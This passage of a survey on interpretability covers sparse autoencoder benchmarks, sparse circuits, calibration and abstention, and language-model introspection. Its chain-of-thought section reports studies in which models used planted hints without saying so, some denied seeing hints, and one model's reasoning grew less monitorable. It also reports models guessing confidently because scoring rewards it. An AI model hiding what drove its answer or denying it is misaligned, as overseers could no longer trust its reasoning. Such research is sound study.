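Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to test autoencoders indirectly. SAEBench trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. It scores each on eight measures. For one of them, a language model is given texts that activate a latent, writes a description of the latent, and then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, except that a machine makes the predictions and they are about one latent, not the network's output.

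Another measure tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without changing related facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language. Other measures check how well a single latent tracks a known concept, or how much feature absorption occurs.

Autoencoders with the best reconstruction for a given number of active latents did not reliably do best on the other measures. A hierarchical design called Matryoshka reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but came first on five of the eight measures when the number of active latents was in the usual range. Bigger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but they worsened absorption. Having fewer active latents often helped human understanding, while having more reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest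 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise and say that the measures can't be combined into a meaningful single score. This is awkward for a definition under which a network is interpretable "to the degree" that its features are few and distinct.

Two of the eight measures failed an audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), by Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench. The audit repeated measurements with different random seeds, tried them on artificial data with known features, and tracked them during training. Both failed measures test whether deleting a small group of latents removes one concept and spares the others. On artificial data, one measure's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 under reasonable changes to the setup. Matryoshka's five wins include both of these measures, so its lead is less secure than it seemed.

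In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They took Pythia models, which are transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size. Then they trained autoencoders on both the original and the random networks. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder and judged whether marked words in a text matched the descriptions.

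In the larger models, the scores for random networks were surprisingly close to those for trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network random noise in place of its usual encoding of each token, and the scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it could not detect whether the network had learned anything.

The type of latent explains much of this. In random networks, many latents responded to just one word, such as "small" or "tasks". Even a random network preserves information about which word it received, and "responds to the word *small*" is an easy description to get right. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions, such as one that responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders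 may well capture more in trained networks, and that average scores don't show it.

Other researchers mostly accepted the result but disagreed about how much it matters. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one participant reports that Karvonen, Samuel Marks and others considered the findings valid but partly a product of the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bricken and others in which the scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their own smallest models, but it narrowed in the larger ones. It seems that a high average score is weak evidence about a network's learned computation, but that individual latents can still be informative.

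Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoders captured 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

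Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal autoencoders. One version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room to learn, so calling it "random" slightly overstates the constraint. Still, if these dictionaries do about as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests, passing the tests doesn't show that a dictionary is right.

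The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Locatello and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the seed in disentangled representations. An analyst who reports that a network uses certain features should probably say which of them reappear with a different seed.

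### Small circuits in networks with few connections

Even a perfect dictionary describes only a layer's representation, not how features in one layer produce those in the next. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. Circuits built from sparse features can still be very large. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier method explained behaviour with circuits of thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

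Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number allowed. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. They also limited activations, but much less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

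To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, a search procedure removed neurons and other small components, replacing each one's activation with its average value, to find the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The score is the number of non-zero weights left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

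Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require stricter causal tests.

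One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. An early layer computes two features: whether a token is a quotation mark, and which type it is. A later layer uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers move information between tokens. It finds the opening mark with the first feature and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, and only 41 connections link its main components to the rest of the network.

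Another circuit decides whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages these marks over all the tokens so far. If the average is high, the network treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

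This is better evidence of understanding than any score for individual latents, because Gao and colleagues used their account of the process to predict the network's outputs on a new type of input. It comes close to forward simulation, but the predictions came from experts who had spent about a day on each circuit and had picked three tasks that looked simple. Even then, this description simplifies the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. It also leaves out components with another 1,217 connections.

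Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

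Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They describe these results as preliminary.

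*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes this approach as interpretability by design, in which the architecture makes features accessible from the start so that researchers don't have to untangle them later. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

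A feature with few connections can still have more than one meaning. In the more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. The strength of some features' activation also carried information, as with the bracket average, so knowing when such a feature is active explains only part of its role. A circuit is small only relative to one task, and the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so someone who understands all 20 circuits may still be unable to predict what the network will do on another task.

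## Self-cognition as knowing when the answer may be wrong

Gao and colleagues traced a circuit to find out where a network would fail, but few users can do this, so a warning from the network itself would be useful. In this sense of self-cognition, a network's confidence should match how often it is right and drop when an input is unlike the training data. Dell'Aversana (2024), in *An introduction to Self-Aware Deep Learning for medical imaging and diagnosis*, uses "self-aware" similarly, for a network that monitors its own performance and estimates its confidence.

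### Does the confidence match the error rate?

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1,

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, for example, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this exactly, because in a finite test few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups the answers into bins of similar confidence:

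ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, so the gap is 0.15. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right, so the gap is 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

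The choice of bins can change the result. If 30 of those 40 answers had been right, the two bins would give an error of 0.15. A single wide bin would give only 0.03, because the overconfident and underconfident answers would partly cancel out.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The network in the original example scores 0.222.

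Guo and colleagues found that accurate networks can be badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, although they don't claim to have proved the cause.

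They suggest that how networks train may explain this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, this late stage of training reduced the share of wrong labels on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse, so someone tracking only accuracy would have kept training.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair. The network's last layer gives each label k a score zₖ, and the confidence becomes

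max over k of exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a single positive number. At T = 1 this is the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels of a set of examples most probable, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains. Guo and colleagues used examples held back from training and found this method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

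In the yes-or-no example, T = 2 turns 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%. The calibration error falls from 0.09 to 0.02, but the network makes the same 31 mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since the method can't reduce accuracy. It also means a tester can greatly improve a network's calibration without changing what the network has learned.

### Declining to answer

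A user can ignore answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, or an engineer can program the system to withhold them. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

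The example network has a risk of 31% if it answers every question. If it answers only the 60 questions on which it is most confident, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 25%. The table compares this network with its temperature-scaled version and with a network that makes the same predictions but gives every prediction a confidence of 69%, the overall accuracy.

| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Brier score | Risk at 60% coverage |
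|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 25% |
| 75% or 55%, after temperature scaling | 0.02 | 0.209 | 25% |
| 69% for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 31% on average |

The network whose confidence is always 69% has a calibration error of zero and a better Brier score than the original network. But its confidence can't help decide which answers to trust, so using it to withhold 40 answers is the same as withholding 40 at random. Any test of self-cognition therefore has to check both that confidence is calibrated and that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

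Some methods guarantee a limit on errors, but the guarantee can be easy to misread. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes conformal abstention, which controls the probability of a wrong answer across all questions, including those the system declines to answer. For example, if a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, that probability is 15%, but a user who receives an answer faces a 25% risk that it is wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold for abstaining.

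### Inputs unlike the training data

A network has aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty in the data, when the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to show whether an animal is a dog or a wolf, and more training won't restore the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty in the model, arises when the network's training never covered the question, and more training examples can reduce it.

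A single confidence figure can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and it may not show epistemic uncertainty at all. The probabilities of the labels always add up to 100%, so a network trained on dogs and wolves has to divide that total between them even when the photograph shows a bus. This helps explain why networks can be confident about images that resemble white noise.

An ensemble can separate the two types of uncertainty to some extent. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If each network is unsure, the input is probably ambiguous, but if each is sure and they disagree, the training data probably didn't determine the answer. Entropy measures the disagreement, as in this example with two networks.

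| Photograph | Probability of "wolf", network 1 | Probability of "wolf", network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar animal | 99% | 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both cases, and only the disagreement between the networks shows that the second photograph is unfamiliar. The method multiplies the computation by the number of networks. It also fails if all of them make the same mistake, which is a real possibility because they learned from the same data.

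Other detectors compare the new input's representation, meaning its activations at a given layer, with those of the training images, and flag the input if it is far from all of them. How well this works depends on what the layer encodes. Engstrom and colleagues found that two images that look completely different can have nearly the same representation in an ordinary network, so an unfamiliar image could pass as a familiar one.

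A threshold set on one kind of question may also fail on another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that Kamath and colleagues found a question-answering model's raw confidence can be unreliable when the subject changes. They trained a separate program to predict the model's errors, and including some examples from outside the original subject in its training helped. That works only if someone knows roughly what unfamiliar questions to expect.

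### Confidence in language models

A language model can express confidence by assigning probabilities to possible answers or by stating a percentage in words. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities of the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

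Companies usually train chatbots further on human ratings of their answers. After this kind of training, Kadavath and colleagues' models looked badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warn that heavier training of this kind might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

In one test on open questions, a model wrote an answer and was then asked whether that answer was correct. The probabilities it gave to "True" were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no examples. They improved when the prompt included worked examples and, on short-answer tasks, when it also included several other answers by the same model.

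Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they could answer it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". To get training data, they had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. They trained the models on questions alone, but the estimates also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they added an encyclopedia article containing the answer.

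The table shows how well P(IK) carried over to other tasks. The first figure in each cell is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it usually can't. Random guessing would give 0.5. The second figure is the Brier score, which would be 0.25 for a model that always predicted 50%.

| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
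|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether the models could answer them, though the percentages were inaccurate. On story completion, P(IK) was uniformly low, and its Brier score was much worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. So the models had learned something general about which questions they could answer, but the percentages were unreliable on new tasks.

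Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models, A and B, of the same design and size but trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each model's P(IK) therefore contains some information about that particular model, but a difference of about six percentage points is small.

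In a second experiment, both models were trained to predict which questions A could answer, and they did equally well (0.863). When both were trained to predict which questions B could answer, B did better (0.872 against 0.846). If self-cognition requires special access to one's own knowledge, these results are only weak evidence of it.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Chatbots often give a confident answer when they should decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains separately how these errors begin and why they persist.

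Hallucinations begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

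In these proofs, "calibrated" refers more narrowly to how much probability the model gives to whole groups of texts, not to its confidence in one answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge of the language can meet their condition by making every text equally likely, which is another case of calibration without information. They also reject the idea that errors are inevitable, because a system can always answer "I don't know".

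The errors persist, they argue, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

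p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper has 2, apparently a slip). An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 90% the expected score is 0.6, so it should answer. A tester can then vary t and check whether the model's answers change accordingly, without asking it for a percentage.

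A peer-reviewed version of the argument has since appeared as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from developers training them to do well on such tests.

### Recent measurements

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one and declining scores nothing, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions and reported a best score of 4.8, with only three models above zero. In 2026, when GPT-6 Astra topped the list, Artificial Analysis put the best score at 44.

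Some of that rise may come from models knowing more facts rather than judging better when to decline. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), dropped questions that had become too easy. It also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

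Roughly 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, against 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's, but Claude Fable 5.1 answered far more questions. These scores give only one point on each model's curve of risk against coverage, so we can't tell whether Claude Fable 5.1 would do as well as Gemini 4 Carbon if it declined more often. The hallucination rate is even harder to interpret alone, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect 0%.

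*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the confidence that models state in their answers. It gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

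Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always gave 25% as their confidence would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The near tie between the volunteer and the best models is a little misleading, because the Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, but actually scored about half that. On this comparison, the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a very small sample.

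ffrench-Constant and colleagues also caution that a stated percentage may partly reflect how a model follows instructions. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to say 25%, the figure for a blind guess among four options, even though they were right much more often.

### Is this interpretability?

Guo and colleagues say that calibrated confidence is important for interpretability. People have an intuitive grasp of probability, so a calibrated confidence figure helps them decide when to trust a network whose decisions are otherwise hard to interpret. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is only 60% likely to be right can order another test.

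Confidence can also help people predict what a model will do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calculated the confidence of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from the probabilities it gave to four answer options. When the model was then allowed to decline to answer, this confidence predicted when it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other predictor, including question difficulty. This is a modest form of forward simulation, because it predicts the model's behaviour and not just its errors. But it requires access to the probabilities, which many chatbot users don't have.

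One objection to this definition is that a network's confidence doesn't explain its answer. Suppose one network diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs in a chest X-ray, and another does so from a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images. Both could assign their diagnoses 80% confidence and be right 80% of the time. The difference matters a great deal once the hospital replaces the machine, but the doctor could not have learned of it from the confidence scores.

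Calibration, like plain accuracy, fails Lipton's check because a tester can measure it from outputs and right answers. Requiring confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones excludes the network that always outputs 69% confidence, but a tester can measure that separation in the same way. The confidence need not come from the network. An engineer chooses the temperature, and Kamath and colleagues used a separate program to predict errors. Similarly, a weather service could publish accurate error rates for a forecasting model that nobody understands.

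Calibrated and informative confidence therefore seems better classed as a kind of reliability than as a definition of interpretability. A user can tell from it which answers need an explanation, but it doesn't provide one. Kadavath and colleagues similarly separate calibration and self-knowledge from explainability in their list of what honesty in an AI system involves. They describe explainability as whether a system reveals its "thinking" completely and faithfully.

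## Self-cognition as reporting on one's own computation

Self-cognition can also mean that a network correctly reports how it reached its answer, which is more demanding than having well-founded confidence in that answer. Some researchers build networks whose structure is meant to guarantee a correct report. Others study language models, which readily describe their own reasoning, and test whether those descriptions are correct.

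### Networks that output their own explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a weighted sum, which is easy to read because each weight shows how much its input contributes. They keep the sum, but replace the raw inputs with a small number of concepts and let the weights change from one input to the next:

f(x) = θ₁(x) · h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x) · hₖ(x)

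Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the concept's weight for that input. Deep networks can compute both. The explanation lists the concepts and their weights. It can't leave out a term because the network adds up exactly these terms to get its output.

That guarantees little unless something limits the weights. Suppose there is one concept, with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the output is 9 and the explanation gives a weight of 3. A user would expect raising x by 0.1 to add 0.3 to the output, but it adds 0.61, because the weight rises too. Training therefore includes a stability penalty on

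‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient and J(x) is a table of how fast each concept changes as each number in the input changes. The product θ(x)ᵀ J(x) is what the gradient would be if the weights stayed fixed. In the example the gap is 6 − 3 = 3. When it is close to zero, the network behaves, near each input, like the weighted sum in its explanation.

For tabular data, the concepts can be the inputs themselves. For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had the network learn its concepts, with a penalty that kept few of them active. They illustrated each concept with the training images that activated it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

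The penalty reduced accuracy on digits only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the network reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for its size, but Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.25%. The self-explaining network's explanations were far more stable under small input changes than those of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, although only that network had been trained for stability.

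These explanations cover only the last step of the network's computation. In one case the network labelled a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". That is useful, but it doesn't explain how the network recognised the background or why it gave the background that weight. For images, separate deep networks compute the concepts and the weights, and both are as hard to interpret as any other deep network.

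Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, doubts that simple models can replace deep networks on complex data. He argues that deep networks mostly interpolate between training examples, so a short list of rules will misdescribe them. But people trust each other even though brains are also opaque, partly because they can explain their decisions. This trust is justified only if the explanation is honest and matches what happened in the brain. Elton wants AI systems to meet a similar standard by giving an explanation with each decision and a confidence level for both.

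Elton discusses two networks that classify lung nodules, one by Shen and others and one by LaLonde and others. Each outputs a diagnosis and scores for visual attributes such as roundness and texture. Their designers say the attribute scores explain the diagnosis, because the two sets of outputs branch off from shared layers. Elton objects that nobody has shown that the diagnosis depends on the attributes. The network could compute roundness for the attribute branch without using it in the diagnosis branch.

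To check, he proposes a score for each attribute Aⱼ, based on the activations Lᵢ in the layer where the branches separate and the diagnosis D:

R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ I(Lᵢ;D) · I(Lᵢ;Aⱼ)

The score is high when the same activations carry information about both the diagnosis and the attribute. This is a reasonable first check, but a network can score high even when its explanation is false. If cancerous nodules tend to be irregular, an activation that encodes roundness will carry information about the diagnosis even if the diagnostic branch gives it a weight of zero. To find out whether the branch uses the activation, a tester has to change the activation and see whether the diagnosis changes.

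### What a true self-report requires

Researchers use *introspection* to mean a model's report on its own internal state, when the report depends causally on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) starts with two criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different report. If a chatbot correctly says it is a transformer, the report is accurate but may not be grounded, because the chatbot may only be repeating something from its training.

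Lindsey also requires the influence to be internal. A model that has just written three sentences about bread can conclude from its own text that it is preoccupied with bread, but so can anyone else who reads it. Philosophers use the term privileged access for self-knowledge that doesn't depend on observing your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without watching yourself but other people have to infer from your face or your words. Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing a model's reports about itself with the predictions of an outside observer who has the same data on its behaviour.

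An accurate and grounded report helps explain a network even if an outside observer could have reached the same conclusion. Comparing the network with such an observer is mainly useful as evidence of whether the report is grounded. If an observer with no access to the network's internal state is equally accurate, the report's accuracy alone gives no reason to think it drew on that state.

Lindsey's last criterion is that the model must represent its state as its own, not just turn it into words. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a similar requirement in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. This could detect interventions reliably without self-monitoring in the sense they require. But a user who wanted to know about interventions could still rely on the rule, so this criterion seems to matter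 more for comparing models with people than for interpretability.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text faithfully explains the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

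In 2023, Turpin and others gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed this pattern in their own answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the early experiments shifted models' answers substantially, but the written reasoning never mentioned the cause. In 2025, Chen and others planted hints in a similar test, and the models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes models that denied seeing any hint while using it.

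Models trained by trial and error to reason at length are better at reporting what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues into exam questions and looked at cases where the cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. They also found evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, make its reasoning less faithful.

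*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might decide a close choice between two answers while the written steps still describe how the model narrowed the options down to those two. The steps would be accurate but incomplete, and if the hint was wrong, the user would need to know about it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these questions, but not entirely faithful.

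Another type of test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. These tests are possible because a model reads its own text as it writes, so its reasoning can be part of the computation as well as a report on it. If inserting a mistake into one step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

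*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. A model's reasoning has low monitorability when it omits key factors, even if the reasoning otherwise seems faithful. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Binder and others tested privileged access in 2024 by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model was slightly better than its twin at predicting which questions it could answer. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's models may have predicted their behaviour by simulating it. That would count as privileged access, but a model can predict what it will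 do without knowing why.

In 2025, Song and others (a different group from the one that tested ROAR) found no such advantage. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that the models in this study were fairly small.

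Song and others also asked models to report their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated other models' temperatures. A model can answer correctly from the text alone, since any reader can guess that erratic prose came from a high temperature.

A model can also answer a question about its activations correctly by using only the input. Steinmetz Yalon and others gave models prompts that contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as one saying that France's capital is Rome. The model then had to predict a label, derived from its activations, for the strength of one of the two beliefs. Llama 3 70B predicted the label for its original belief correctly 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial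 encodings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50%. The model's success is therefore not evidence that it was reporting on its own activations.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Ji-An and others, who had models predict labels derived from the models' own activations for short descriptions of right and wrong actions. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction in activation space, unrelated to what the descriptions meant, the models were barely more accurate than if they had always guessed the more common label.

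The best evidence that models can describe what drives their decisions comes from Plunkett and others. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using a randomly generated weight for each attribute, for example counting price twice as much as size. The models could then state these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Plunkett and others acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge about themselves during training, rather than observing the decision as it happened. This hardly matters to a user who wants to know what a decision was based on, as long as the stored knowledge stays correct.

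### Detecting concepts placed in the activations

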